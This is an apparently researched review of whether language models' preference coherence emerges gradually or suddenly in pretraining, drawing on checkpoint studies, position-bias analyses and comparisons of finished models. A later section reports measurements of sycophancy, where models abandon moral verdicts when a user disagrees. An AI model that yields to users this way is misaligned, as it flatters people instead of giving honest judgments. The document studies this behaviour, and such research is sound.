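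Baherwani and colleagues counted a skill as learned at the first checkpoint where the correct token was the most likely one. They also plotted the probability of the correct token, which does not depend on this threshold. It stayed very low and then jumped between one checkpoint and the next. The timing varied widely between seeds, and some of the smallest models never learned to copy the string. Larger models learned it earlier on average, and all ten runs succeeded at 160 million parameters and above.

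Probability slightly distorts the shape of a transition, because a steady change in logits gives an S-shaped curve. Suppose only two tokens are plausible, and the correct token's logit rises evenly from 10 below the other's to 10 above it over 143 intervals. The probability then changes by at most 3.5 percentage points in any interval, so a leap from near zero in a single interval requires the logits to change much faster. Each interval here is 1,000 steps, or about 2.1 billion tokens, so "sudden" means within 0.7% of the run.

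To find the cause, Baherwani and colleagues took the last checkpoint before each jump and replaced the attention patterns of selected heads with those from the next checkpoint, leaving everything else unchanged. Replacing the patterns of 16 heads recovered most of the later model's performance. Some improvement was expected, because they had chosen those heads for their effect on the same prompt, but such a large improvement suggests that the attention patterns were what the earlier model lacked.

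Such patterns are called sparse because only a few of the earlier tokens matter. The training signal is weak until an attention head happens to attend to the right ones. In a synthetic task, the colour of each cell in a row depended on three neighbouring cells in the previous row. The longer the rows, the longer the models went without making progress. With rows of 512 cells, they made none in 10,000 steps. When the experimenters nudged the attention heads towards the right cells, the models began learning after about 100 steps, regardless of row length.

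The seeds matter much more here than they did for induction heads, whose timing barely varied. This is plausibly because nearly every text contains repeated pairs of tokens, so training strongly and constantly favors forming induction heads. In the Pythia experiments, even small models also learned early to complete a repeated word. Skills that need rarer or longer-range patterns depend more on chance.

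Within one task, the timing varied between prompts. On the copying task in the largest models, the heads that mattered for different prompts overlapped 4.7 times as much as random sets of heads would, but the models learned to solve those prompts at different training steps. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that a model may learn a procedure all at once but learn to apply it to different prompts at different times. They caution that their tasks are elementary and their models have fewer than a billion parameters.

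### How averaging hides the jumps

Suppose five runs differ only in their seeds. The cycle probability drops abruptly from 25% to 5% in all five, at 40, 80, 120, 160 and 200 billion tokens respectively.

| Billion tokens | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Run 5 | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0 |
| 60 | 5% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 21% | 8 points |
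| 100 | 5% | 5% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 17% | 9.8 points |
| 140 | 5% | 5% | 5% | 25% | 25% | 13% | 9.8 points |
| 180 | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% | 25% | 9% | 8 points |
| 220 | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% | 0 |

The average cycle probability falls in a straight line through 21, 17, 13 and 9%, but no single run ever has any of these values. The jumps show up in the standard deviation across runs, which is large in the middle and zero at both ends. If all five runs had declined steadily together, the average would be the same but the standard deviation would be zero throughout.

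Aligning the curves at their steepest drops before averaging them would recover the jump for the runs in the table. With noisy measurements, it can also create a false jump, because every noisy curve has a steepest drop somewhere and aligning those drops makes them add together.

### Phases that look the same in every run

Other aspects of pretraining hardly depend on the seed. In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) analysed 1,418 checkpoints of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. The models included transformers, the most common architecture for language models, and two other architectures. They took tens of thousands of words in ordinary sentences and compared the probability each checkpoint gave each word with simple statistics of the training data.

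The statistics were n-gram probabilities, which predict a word from the n − 1 words before it. A 1-gram probability is how common the word is, and a 2-gram probability is how often it follows the previous word. Every model's predictions first came to resemble 1-gram probabilities, then 2-gram probabilities, then those based on longer stretches, while the resemblance to the shorter ones weakened. The curves for different seeds nearly coincided. In the 18 models that Michaelov and colleagues trained themselves, different models' predictions at the same step had a correlation of at least 0.93 from step 80 onwards, even between architectures. Word frequency, n-gram probabilities and similarity of meaning to the context together explained up to 98% of the variation in the models' predictions.

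This is compatible with the Pythia results because it describes an average over many words, which a skill such as copying a string of numbers would barely affect. The words also came from single sentences, which contain little for an induction head to copy. The study does show that models acquire broad statistical knowledge on a regular schedule, in overlapping stages.

Li, Agrawal and colleagues, in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, found regular phases inside the network. They tracked how many independent directions the hidden states of OLMo-2 and Pythia models make use of. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of the total variation that lie along each direction, the effective number of directions is

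exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Four equal shares give 4. If one direction has 97% of the variation and three others have 1% each, the result is about 1.2.

This number collapsed during the first steps of training, then grew two- to threefold, then shrank again, while the loss fell almost steadily. In the expanding phase, the models' predictions increasingly matched short word sequences in the training data. Accuracy on SciQ, a multiple-choice science test, improved in both later phases. Accuracy on TriviaQA, where the model has to produce the answer itself, rose suddenly, mostly in the shrinking phase.

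The geometry is a graded measure, so its turning points don't come from a threshold. The TriviaQA jump might, because each answer is scored as either right or wrong. Li and colleagues attribute the difference between the two tests partly to TriviaQA needing information from further back in the text, but the link between geometry and accuracy is a correlation. A turning point can also be gradual, as when a quantity rises slowly, levels off and then falls slowly.

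### Would preferences behave the same way?

Nobody has identified a circuit for comparing outcomes, so any comparison between preference coherence and these transitions is inference, though it has some basis. To choose between a kayak and a parrot, a model has to find both descriptions in the prompt, bring some assessment of each to the position where it answers, and compare them. Attention heads find the descriptions, and most of the other tokens are irrelevant, so the necessary attention patterns may well be sparse. The model could use the same circuit for all 124,750 pairs in a set of 500 outcomes. Heads can match by meaning as well as by exact token. For example, Olsson and colleagues found an induction head in their largest model that helps to translate between languages.

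But choosing between two options depends less on attention than copying does. A head that attends to the right number only has to copy it. Attending to both the kayak and the parrot isn't enough to determine which is better, because the model also needs to know about kayaks and parrots. Models pick up such knowledge from many different texts, presumably a bit at a time. To rank hundreds of outcomes consistently, a model needs this knowledge about nearly all of them.

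The training signal for coherent preferences is weaker too than the one for induction heads. Repeated phrases throughout the data directly reward induction heads. In experiments with artificial text, *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* found that the heads failed to form when repetitions were too rare or too unreliable. Few texts compare options such as a parrot and a train ticket, and different writers would prefer different ones. But a single writer is usually fairly consistent, so a model might still predict text better by inferring a writer's tastes and applying them throughout a document.

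A simple calculation shows how a comparison circuit that forms suddenly could combine with knowledge that grows gradually. Suppose a model has learned enough to place a share k of the outcomes on its scale. Before the circuit forms, the model picks one of any two outcomes at random. Afterward, it always picks the higher one if it can place both, and otherwise still picks at random.

If the model can place all three outcomes in a triple, its choices never form a cycle. If it can place only two, say a above b, a cycle requires it to choose b over c and c over a, which happens a quarter of the time. If it can place one or none, all three choices are coin flips, and the chance of a cycle is again a quarter. The cycle probability is therefore 25% × (1 − k³), and decisiveness is k².

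| Share of outcomes the model can place | Decisiveness with the circuit | Cycle probability with the circuit |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.04 | 24.8% |
| 50% | 0.25 | 21.9% |
| 80% | 0.64 | 12.2% |
| 90% | 0.81 | 6.8% |
| 100% | 1 | 0 |

Without the circuit, decisiveness is 0 and the cycle probability is 25% in every row. If the circuit forms when the model can place half the outcomes, the cycle probability falls by only about 3 percentage points, and the rest of the improvement follows gradually as the model learns more. If it forms when the model can place 90% of them, the probability falls by 18 points at once. The same sudden event can therefore look minor or dramatic depending on when it happens. These numbers are only illustrative, because the calculation treats knowledge as all-or-nothing, which real knowledge is not.

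If a comparison circuit formed as early as induction heads do, within the first few percent of a run, the model would still know little about most outcomes, so coherence should grow gradually as it learns about them. A large jump would require the circuit to form late. Some skills did emerge late in the Pythia models, though only in small models and on simple tasks. For a broad set of 500 outcomes, a mostly gradual rise seems more likely, perhaps with a visible step for outcomes the model already knows well when the circuit forms.

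The two accounts make different predictions about a training run.

| Observation | If a shared circuit is what the model lacks | If knowledge of the outcomes is what it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Order of improvement | Most topics become coherent within one short stretch | Familiar topics become coherent long before obscure ones |
| Different seeds | Every run jumps, possibly at different steps | The curves are smooth and nearly coincide |
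| Hidden states before the rise | They already predict much of the final ranking | They predict it only for outcomes the model knows |
| Copying later attention patterns into an earlier checkpoint | Much of the coherence appears early | Little changes |

None of these observations would settle the matter alone. Topics might improve at different times even with a shared circuit, as the copying prompts did in the Pythia models. Runs might also jump at almost the same step, as they do when induction heads form. Copying attention patterns comes closest to a causal test, but a negative result could mean either that the earlier checkpoint lacks knowledge of the outcomes or that the comparison takes place in the MLP layers, which this method doesn't transfer.

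## What comparisons between finished models show

Most of the evidence on preference coherence comes from comparing weak finished models with strong ones. In most of these comparisons, stronger models are more coherent, at least over a wide range of ability. The shape of the trend and its connection with training are much less clear.

### Coherence against benchmark scores

Mazeika and colleagues tested 18 open-weight and 5 proprietary models and plotted each coherence score against MMLU accuracy. The table gives the correlations, the share of the variation a straight line would explain, and the scores of GPT-4o and the simulated random chooser.

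| Measure | Correlation with MMLU | Variation explained | Random chooser | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 0.873 | 76% | 58.7% | 90.3% |
| Logarithm of cycle probability | −0.787 | 62% | −0.484 | −1.61 |
| Utility-model accuracy | 0.756 | 57% | 50.3% | 92.0% |

Average confidence is decisiveness on another scale, and 90.3% corresponds to a decisiveness of 0.81.

Mazeika and colleagues write that the cycle probability falls below 1% in the largest models. GPT-4o's is higher, at 2.5% (a base-10 logarithm of −1.61). The random chooser's is 33%, so GPT-4o's choices form cycles about a thirteenth as often as random ones.

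There is less evidence from linear probes. The main chart shows accuracy improving with size, but it covers only three Llama models, with 1, 8 and 70 billion parameters, each from a different release. Each model is about eight or nine times as large as the one before, so a gradual rise in accuracy would look the same as a sudden one.

In the first version of the paper, released in February 2025, Mazeika and colleagues concluded that "genuine internal utilities" had emerged. The later version, for the NeurIPS conference, drops the word "genuine", adds the random chooser and a section on limitations, and moves the plots of confidence and cycle probability to an appendix. The description of the trends is the same in both versions.

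### Smooth or stepped

Mazeika and colleagues describe utility-model accuracy as rising steadily and cycle probability as falling sharply. The cycle-probability plot has a logarithmic vertical axis, which affects how sharp the fall looks. If the points lay on a straight line on that axis, from 25% at an MMLU accuracy of 50% to 1% at an accuracy of 90%, the cycle probability would be 25, 11, 5, 2.2 and 1% at accuracies of 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90%. More than half of the fall would happen in the first ten points, so on a linear axis the curve would drop steeply and then flatten.

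The correlations don't show whether coherence emerges gradually or abruptly either. If 23 models were evenly spaced along the MMLU axis and coherence jumped from one fixed value to another halfway along, the correlation would be 0.87, the same as for average confidence. A jump a quarter of the way along would give about 0.75, close to the figure for utility-model accuracy. A gradual linear rise with some scatter can produce the same correlations. Many of the models are also related to others from the same developer, so together they provide less information than 23 unrelated models would.

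Mazeika and colleagues say that coherence emerges with scale, but the horizontal axis of their plots is MMLU accuracy, which is not a measure of size. In their MMLU ranking, Llama 2 13B comes below Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 1.5B. The axis also runs from about 50% to 90%, whereas guessing scores 25%. The plots therefore leave out the range in which a model is still learning to answer multiple-choice questions, which every pretraining run passes through.

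MMLU questions, like the preference questions, are answered with a letter. In the earlier example of a model with fixed utilities and a growing ability to answer, decisiveness rises in proportion to factual accuracy above chance. If that ability appeared abruptly, both scores would jump at the same training step, but plotting one against the other would still give a straight line. A smooth relationship between coherence and capability is therefore compatible with an abrupt change in both.

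### Choosing a task and then doing it

Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, gave 20 models pairs of tasks and required them to carry out the one they chose, whereas a model asked to choose between a kayak and a parrot receives neither. One set of tasks consisted of 200 questions in ten categories, 180 of them from Quora. The other consisted of 180 work tasks from nine economic sectors, taken from OpenAI's GDPval benchmark. The researchers cut off replies to the work tasks after 300 tokens but did not tell the models this before they chose.

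Wang and colleagues measured capability with an index from the firm Artificial Analysis. The models' scores ranged from 12 (Llama 3.1 8B) to 57 (GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro). On the Quora set, capability correlated at −0.67 with the logarithm of the cycle probability and at 0.51 with preference strength. So the trend that Mazeika and colleagues found also appears with newer models, different questions and choices that have consequences.

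The Quora set makes loops somewhat easier to avoid because one of its ten categories consists of 20 synthetic "leisure" questions, which nearly every model liked best. To create these questions, models wrote essays on topics of their choice, and Llama 3.3 70B then generated questions that could plausibly have prompted such essays. A triple can't form a loop if one item always wins, and 30% of the triples include a leisure question. A model that always chose leisure questions and otherwise chose at random would therefore have a cycle probability of 17.5%, compared with 25% for a model that chose entirely at random.

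Position bias matters more. Wang and colleagues randomised the order of each pair but didn't average over both orders when they counted loops. Some of the biases were very large. On the work tasks, Llama 3.3 70B favoured the first option by odds of 257 to 1 when the two tasks were otherwise equally attractive.

A bias of that size can hide a clear ordering. Suppose a model without position bias chooses the better of two neighbouring tasks 88% of the time, and the best over the worst 98% of the time. Its cycle probability is 3%. If we add a position bias of 257 to 1 and show each pair in random order, the cycle probability rises to 25%, although the model's preferences between the tasks haven't changed.

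To see how much position bias affected the trend, Wang and colleagues excluded models that would choose the same position at least 76% of the time when the options were equally attractive.

- On the Quora questions, 14 models remained, and the correlation between capability and cycle probability weakened from −0.67 to −0.60. The rank correlation, which uses only the order of the models, fell from −0.65 to −0.43 and was no longer statistically significant.
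- On the work tasks, 13 models remained, and the correlation was −0.25, which was not significant. With all the models for which scores were available, it ranged from −0.41 to −0.63 on five other capability measures and the release date.

With only 13 models, a correlation of −0.25 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.70 to 0.35. There is therefore little evidence for the trend on the work tasks once position bias is accounted for, though the result doesn't rule it out. The remaining models still range from 16 to 57 on the capability index, so a narrow range of ability does not explain the drop.

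Wang and colleagues prefer the results that include all the models, because loops are incoherent whether they come from position bias or from conflicting preferences. That is reasonable for predicting how a model will behave, but less helpful for finding out whether it has an ordering. Mazeika and colleagues give the example of GPT-4o choosing between a car and a sum of money. It consistently chose the money at $10,000 and the car at $1,000, but at $3,000 it picked option A in both orders. The position bias in this example appears only near the point of indifference, so counting it as a contradiction would miss a sensible ordering.

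Reasoning is another possible explanation for the trend. Nine of the 20 models, including the six weakest, answered without reasoning first. The models that always or sometimes reasoned averaged 94 Elo points of position bias on the Quora questions, compared with 230 for those that didn't, and had about a quarter as much bias on the work tasks. Part of the apparent effect of capability could therefore come from reasoning before answering, which developers mostly teach after pretraining.

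### Transitive but not decisive

The portfolio choices that Buchanan and Foster studied produced almost no loops. Buchanan and Foster report transitivity scores of 0.957 to 1.000, although their table includes one lower score, 0.857 for Claude 4.5 Haiku. They count a triple only if the model prefers a to b and b to c, or the reverse in both cases, and then check whether its choice between a and c agrees. A model choosing at random would pass half of these checks. A score of 0.957 means that 4.3% of the counted triples are loops. The ordinary cycle probability, which is the share of loops among all triples, is lower because the uncounted triples can't be loops.

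Portfolios are also easy to rank consistently because each has only an expected return and a standard deviation. A model that combines the two numbers the same way every time will never form a loop. For the open-weight models, Buchanan and Foster also corrected for position bias and recorded only which option had the higher logit, which removes loops caused by random sampling.

The scores are so high that they leave little room for a trend with model size. Qwen3 14B scores 0.983 and Qwen3 8B scores 0.957, while Llama 3.1 70B scores 1.000 and Llama 3.1 8B scores 0.994. GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini both have perfect scores.

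Preferences can be transitive even when they are very weak. Suppose two portfolios have the same risk, but one has an expected return of 11% and the other 10%. According to the utility functions that Buchanan and Foster fitted, Gemma 4 31B would choose the better one about 80% of the time, and Llama 3.1 8B only 51% of the time. Yet Llama has the higher transitivity score, 0.994 against Gemma's 0.968. If a researcher sampled single answers to close comparisons like this one, Llama's choices would look almost random.

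The same distinction matters for fitted decisiveness. In the paper that introduced this measure, it was higher in more capable models within the same family. It also rose with capability across families, but not steadily among the strongest models. A model that correctly judges two outcomes to be about equally good should be close to 50:50 between them, so decisiveness need not keep rising towards 1. The uneven trend therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the strongest models are less coherent.

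### Why the ladder study found no trend

Ajayi and colleagues concluded from their value ladders that coherence does not emerge with capability, which seems to contradict these results. But a model can fail on their headline score because of small dips in its win rates, even if its majority choices fit a single ordering. Random triples from a varied list of outcomes are a much easier test, because many of those outcomes are far apart in value.

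Llama 3.1 8B, which appears in all four studies, shows how much the choice of test matters. It scores lowest on the capability index among the 20 models in *AI Revealed Preferences*, but is almost perfectly transitive on portfolios. On the ladders, 60% of its curves pass the strict test for small dips, compared with 41% for GPT-5.4 without reasoning, even though GPT-5.4 ties for the highest score on that index.

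The studies also cover different ranges of ability. Mazeika and colleagues included models with as few as 500 million parameters, while most of the models in the ladder study are recent and capable. A narrower range weakens a correlation even when the underlying relationship is the same. If the correlation between cycle probability and MMLU accuracy is −0.79 across all 23 models, and the relationship is linear with even scatter, the correlation would be about −0.54 among models with half the spread in ability and −0.39 among models with a third of the spread. The ladder study compares only a handful of models within each family, so it could easily miss a trend of that size.

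The results are therefore compatible. Gross inconsistency seems to be rarer in stronger models, while finer inconsistencies persist in strong models and do not clearly decline with capability.

### From size to training time

Small finished models might stand in for early checkpoints of a larger one, since loss falls both with model size and over the course of training. Du and colleagues found that models with the same pretraining loss performed about equally well on standard tests, whatever their size and amount of training. But they used the same data, tokenizer and architecture throughout, so their finding may not apply to the comparisons of preferences, which mix models from many developers.

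Even under ideal conditions, the snapshots would be far apart. Suppose a model's loss is a fixed floor plus two parts. One part depends on the number of parameters and the other on the number of training tokens, and each halves when that number increases tenfold. For a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens, let each part be 0.08. The table compares this model with two smaller ones trained on the same tokens.

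| Finished model | Loss above the floor | When the largest model reaches that loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 billion parameters | 0.40 | 100 billion tokens (1% of its run) |
| 7 billion parameters | 0.24 | 1 trillion tokens (10%) |
| 70 billion parameters | 0.16 | 10 trillion tokens (100%) |

If equal loss meant equal coherence, we could use these three models to estimate the largest model's coherence at 1%, 10% and 100% of its training run. We still couldn't distinguish a sudden jump at 20% from a steady rise between 10% and the end, because both would produce the same difference between the two larger models. Adding models of intermediate size would help only if the developer trained them all the same way.

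The finished models differ in much more than their loss. Every model that Mazeika and colleagues list is a chat or instruction-tuned version, and one of their experiments shows how easily post-training can change preferences. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on about 10,000 questions to imitate the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly, and its agreement with the assembly on new questions rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. Stronger models may have had more or better post-training as well as more pretraining, and the plots can't separate the effects of the two.

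Wang and colleagues argue that training objectives don't easily explain many of the preferences they found. For example, when models could choose between a shorter and a longer version of a task, they chose the shorter one more often for dull work, such as sorting words alphabetically, than for creative work of the same length. Developers have no obvious reason to encourage this difference, but it could still be a side effect of post-training. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell which preferences come from pretraining without testing base models.

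Some of the small models on Mazeika and colleagues' list also learned directly from larger ones, a process known as distillation. Google trained Gemma 2 2B and 9B to match the predictions of a larger model. Meta made Llama 3.2 1B and 3B by removing parts of Llama 3.1 8B and then training them using predictions from larger Llama models. A distilled model might inherit preferences it would not have developed from text alone, so it is a poor substitute for an early checkpoint of a large model.

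The models also differ in their training data. Meta trained the Llama 2 models on about 2 trillion tokens and Llama 3.1 on more than 15 trillion, with a different mix of text. Newer models tend to have better data, more post-training and higher benchmark scores. On the Quora questions, release date correlated at −0.69 with the logarithm of the cycle probability, slightly more strongly than the capability index did, at −0.67, so almost anything developers have improved over time could account for the trend.

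Mazeika and colleagues report that the fitted utilities of different models become more alike as capability rises, and suggest that overlapping pretraining data are a cause. But utilities fitted to less noisy choices will look more alike even if the underlying preferences were equally similar all along. Suppose the true utilities of two models have a correlation of 0.9. The observed correlation will be 0.45 if half of the variation in each model's fitted utilities is noise, and 0.86 if only 5% is. Some of the convergence may therefore result from the rise in coherence. Developers also use similar post-training methods, which could make preferences converge even if pretraining did not.

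Finally, a finished small model has been through the last stage of pretraining, which an unfinished large model with the same loss has not reached. Developers usually lower the learning rate in this stage, and many switch to specialised data. If either step makes choices more consistent, the small model will look more coherent than the large checkpoint it is supposed to represent.

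## What checkpoints of the same model show

No published study appears to track transitivity or utility-model fit across the pretraining checkpoints of a single model. The nearest evidence is a few decisiveness scores for models with the same pretraining but different post-training. Less direct evidence comes from studies that follow related dispositions through many checkpoints, such as how readily a model defers to a user's opinion. Much of this evidence concerns what post-training adds, which matters because coherence that arises after pretraining can't have emerged gradually or abruptly during it.

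### Same pretraining, different decisiveness

*Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* measured two finished models that descend from the same midtrained checkpoint of OLMo-3-32B. The Instruct model, which answers directly, has a decisiveness of 61.3 out of 100, the score a model would get if all its choices split about 81 to 19. The Think model, which normally writes out its reasoning first, has 33.2, which corresponds to all choices splitting about 67 to 33.

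Pretraining can't explain the gap, since the two models share all of it. They also share some post-training, because the Instruct version starts from the Think version's first fine-tuned checkpoint (Huang and Cai, *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, 2026). The Think model isn't generally weaker either, scoring 70.2% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, against 66.3% for Instruct.

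But the Think model may only look indecisive because the researchers read its answer before it had reasoned. They used the same method to ask both models whether various people, companies and objects were real. The Instruct model gave real ones a 94% chance of being real and invented ones 22%, while the Think model gave them 77% and 42%. The Think model's gap between real and invented things is 48% of the Instruct model's, and its decisiveness is 54% of the Instruct model's. A model whose immediate answers were less definite on every subject would produce this pattern whatever its preferences. The researchers suspect that the chat format and thinking tokens distort the Think model's belief scores.

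The difference is even larger in a comparison based on Qwen3-14B. The released model scores 65.3, while a control scores 17.6, equivalent to choices that split 59 to 41. The control is the base model trained on another 27 million tokens of educational web text, then fine-tuned on 200,000 examples of chat, science and software engineering.

The comparison leaves out the untouched base model, so the gap of almost 50 points in decisiveness could reflect what full-scale post-training added, what the control's brief training removed, or both. The control also follows instructions poorly. It scores 45% on IFEval, which tests whether a model obeys formatting and length requirements, compared with 82% for the released model with reasoning switched on. The control can evidently handle some multiple-choice questions, since it scores 75% on MMLU, but it may not handle preference prompts equally well.

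Position bias alone might also produce a score close to 17.6. If a model always answered with the same letter, the random order of the options would decide all 12,500 comparisons. Each of the 500 outcomes appears in about 50 comparisons, and some would win more often than others by chance. The fitted utilities would then spread out enough to give a decisiveness of about 16, even if the model had no preferences. A weaker bias would add proportionally less.

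Order effects were large in another model from the same study, a fine-tuned 120-billion-parameter Nemotron. Its raw choices were almost completely decisive, at 98, but they agreed across the two orders only 70% of the time, and its fitted decisiveness was 62.

The scores are therefore good evidence that post-training affects measured decisiveness, but they don't show how much of the effect is on the preferences and how much is on the ability to report them. They also don't measure transitivity, because fitted probabilities can't form loops.

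### Coherence lost within a few hundred steps

The closest thing to a curve of coherence against training steps shows coherence falling. The same researchers fine-tuned the released Qwen3-14B to believe false claims, such as that Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics. Each run used 20,000 documents in batches of 32, or about 625 steps. Averaged over five claims, decisiveness fell from 65.3 to 30.6. It was already down to 33.1 at checkpoints between a quarter and three-eighths of the way through, so more than 90% of the drop happened within the first 235 steps.

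Three points are too few to show the shape of the fall, and a fine-tuning step isn't equivalent to a pretraining step. Still, measured coherence can halve in few enough steps to fit easily between two of Pythia's later public checkpoints, where an equally fast rise would be easy to miss.

Accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, also dropped from 62% to 30% over the same training, so the fall wasn't specific to preferences. Most of the damage disappeared when the researchers trained the base model on the same documents and then added the resulting weight change to the finished model, a procedure they call grafting, which gave a decisiveness of 60.1. OLMo-3-32B Instruct showed the same contrast with a different set of documents. Its decisiveness was 63.4 with a weight change learned before post-training, but only 32 to 44 with changes learned after any post-training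 stage.

The researchers hypothesize that training on documents interferes with the post-training that made the model's preferences coherent. The results fit this hypothesis, but they would look the same if post-training had only taught the model to express existing preferences in its answers, because damaging that ability would also lower the score.

### Directions that form early in pretraining

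Studies of hidden states find relevant structure long before post-training. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) examined 17 pretraining checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B for four traits: evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humor. At each checkpoint, they had the model write passages showing a trait and passages showing its opposite. They took the difference between the average hidden states for the two sets as the direction for that trait. They then pushed the hidden states along this direction while the model wrote new text, and had another model judge whether the trait had become stronger.

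Usable directions appeared in about the first 0.22% of the run. They may exist earlier, but the method only works on a model that can already write coherent text. Directions from the early checkpoints also strengthened the same traits in the fully post-trained model, so post-training had not replaced them with new ones.

The traits emerged at different times. Evil reached its full steering effect by about 12 billion tokens, while humour had barely emerged by the end of pretraining. The directions also kept changing. Their cosine similarity with the final direction, which is 1 for identical directions and about 0 for unrelated ones, was only about 0.3 at first and rose steadily. The result doesn't fit neatly under "gradual" or "abrupt", because recording the first checkpoint where steering worked would show an early onset, while plotting the similarity would show slow refinement of the same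 direction.

Moral categories also seem to form in pretraining. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) compares seven base models with their instruction-tuned versions. The researchers used short scenarios to find a direction for each of five moral concerns (care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity), then checked whether Reddit posts that people had labelled with a concern lay further along its direction. They conclude that this structure emerges from pretraining and that post-training changes parts of it. The study includes no intermediate checkpoints, so it doesn't show when the structure forms.

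A direction for loyalty isn't a preference, though, and a model may have one without using it to choose.

### From a stable direction to a choice

Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, tested whether a direction of this kind affects choices at different stages of training. Valence means how good or bad a state is. They took the difference between a model's hidden states for passages about pleasant states, such as contentment, and unpleasant ones, such as dread. The experiment then had four steps:

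1. The model visits two places with meaningless names, such as Zone K7 and Zone M2, six times each, and writes a few sentences about each visit.
2. During visits to one of the zones, the experimenters push the hidden states towards the pleasant or the unpleasant end.
3. They stop pushing and ask which zone the model would like to continue in.
4. They have the model reread the same transcript without any pushing and ask again.

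The second answer shows how much the words alone influence the choice. Because the visible text is identical, any difference between the two answers must come from the stored hidden states.

To see when these effects arise, Berg and Kaiser ran 80 such sessions through four versions of OLMo-2-32B: the base model and the checkpoints after fine-tuning, preference optimisation and reinforcement learning. The transcripts all came from the final version. The effect of the hidden states was small in the base model, grew after fine-tuning, was close to its final size after preference optimisation, and shrank very slightly after reinforcement learning. The valence direction hardly changed, with cosine similarities close to 1 between all four versions.

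So a direction can exist by the end of pretraining and still have little influence on what the model chooses. This is the clearest available demonstration that preference-like behaviour can lag behind the representation it uses.

However, the base model may have responded weakly because it did not treat the final prompt as a question about the descriptions. The words alone barely affected its choices either, and a reader who understood the question would presumably prefer a zone described as pleasant. If that explanation is right, post-training taught the model to answer the question, and the link between valence and choice might already have been there. The study also covers only one model family at four stages, none of them partway through pretraining.

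### The average settles before the details do

Researchers have followed sycophancy, the tendency to give in to a user's opinion, more closely through training than any other related disposition. Huang and Cai measured it at 741 checkpoints from 30 training paths, including 504 pretraining checkpoints. Each trial starts with a short moral account, such as one whose narrator gives peanut cookies to a friend with a deadly allergy. The researchers then insert a verdict, "wrong" or "acceptable", as if the model had given it. The user disagrees or makes a neutral remark, and the model gives a second verdict.

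The main score is continuous. It is the probability that the model abandons its first verdict after the user states the opposite opinion, minus the same probability after a neutral remark.

In OLMo-3 7B, the score rose from 0.24 at the end of the first pretraining stage to 0.59 after 2,000 steps of midtraining, the stage that introduced instruction data. This rise appeared when the prompt marked the turns with plain "User" and "Assistant" labels. When the prompt used the model's own chat template instead, the early checkpoints failed a basic comprehension check.

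Sycophancy developed differently in other models. K2-Horizon 3.7B was already sycophantic at its first available checkpoint and showed no sustained trend over the next 52. Apertus v1 8B's sycophancy stayed between 0.08 and 0.26 through pretraining, then rose from 0.10 to 0.27 with fine-tuning. If coherence behaves similarly, it may emerge gradually in some models and abruptly in others, because the timing would depend on each developer's data.

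Huang and Cai also recorded which of the 240 accounts made each model yield most. They tested how well an earlier checkpoint's pattern predicts the released model's pattern. A score of 0 means the earlier pattern adds nothing beyond that checkpoint's answers without pressure, and 1 means a perfect match.

| Source of the prediction | OLMo-3 7B Instruct | OLMo-3 7B Think |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.09 | 0.04 |
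| Best model from another post-training route | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Own checkpoint after fine-tuning | 0.53 | 0.89 |
| Own checkpoint after preference optimisation | 0.92 | 0.91 |

The pattern barely persisted during pretraining. In the OLMo, Apertus and SmolLM3 runs, the median score between neighbouring checkpoints was between 0.01 and 0.13. K2-Horizon was more stable, with medians of 0.60 in its 3.7-billion-parameter version and 0.43 in the larger one, but its pattern still predicted little about the released model.

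These scores deliberately exclude whatever a model's answers without pressure could explain, which was a median of 71% of the variation in how much the stated opinion moved its verdicts on different moral accounts. An ordering of outcomes is more like the answers without pressure than like the effects of pressure, so it could be much more stable than the table suggests.

The result does show why average coherence isn't enough to tell whether preferences have settled. A model could have the same decisiveness and low cycle probability at two neighbouring checkpoints while ranking the outcomes differently at each.

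### Behaviour that switches back and forth

In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) found behaviour that repeatedly appears and disappears, unlike the possible curves considered so far, which all rise and stay up. They tested checkpoints of OLMo 3 and Apertus on prompts where an easy pattern conflicts with the actual task. In one test, the prompt contains 32 simple sums whose answers run in order from 1 to 32. The next question is 68 − 62. A model that does the arithmetic answers 6, and one that continues the pattern answers 33.

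OLMo 3 32B got 81% of these questions right at 2.17 trillion tokens, none at 2.19 trillion, and 81.7% at 2.21 trillion. Someone would report that the ability emerged suddenly if they had only the last two checkpoints, or that nothing changed if they had only the first and last.

Several obvious explanations don't account for the swings. The swings remained when Wen and colleagues plotted the probability of the right answer minus that of the wrong one, although this measure also flattens near its extremes, so log-odds would be more convincing. Scores on ten ordinary datasets stayed stable throughout. The changing data mixture of midtraining can't be responsible, because the study uses only checkpoints from main pretraining, where the data are randomly shuffled. One more training step hardly changed the answers, and averaging the weights of five checkpoints reduced the swings but didn't remove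 them.

Wen and colleagues suggest that simple and general circuits compete for limited capacity, and that the data in each stretch of training determine which type prevails. In a small follow-up on the arithmetic test, they continued training on data selected to favour one type or the other, and the behaviour stabilised in the intended direction.

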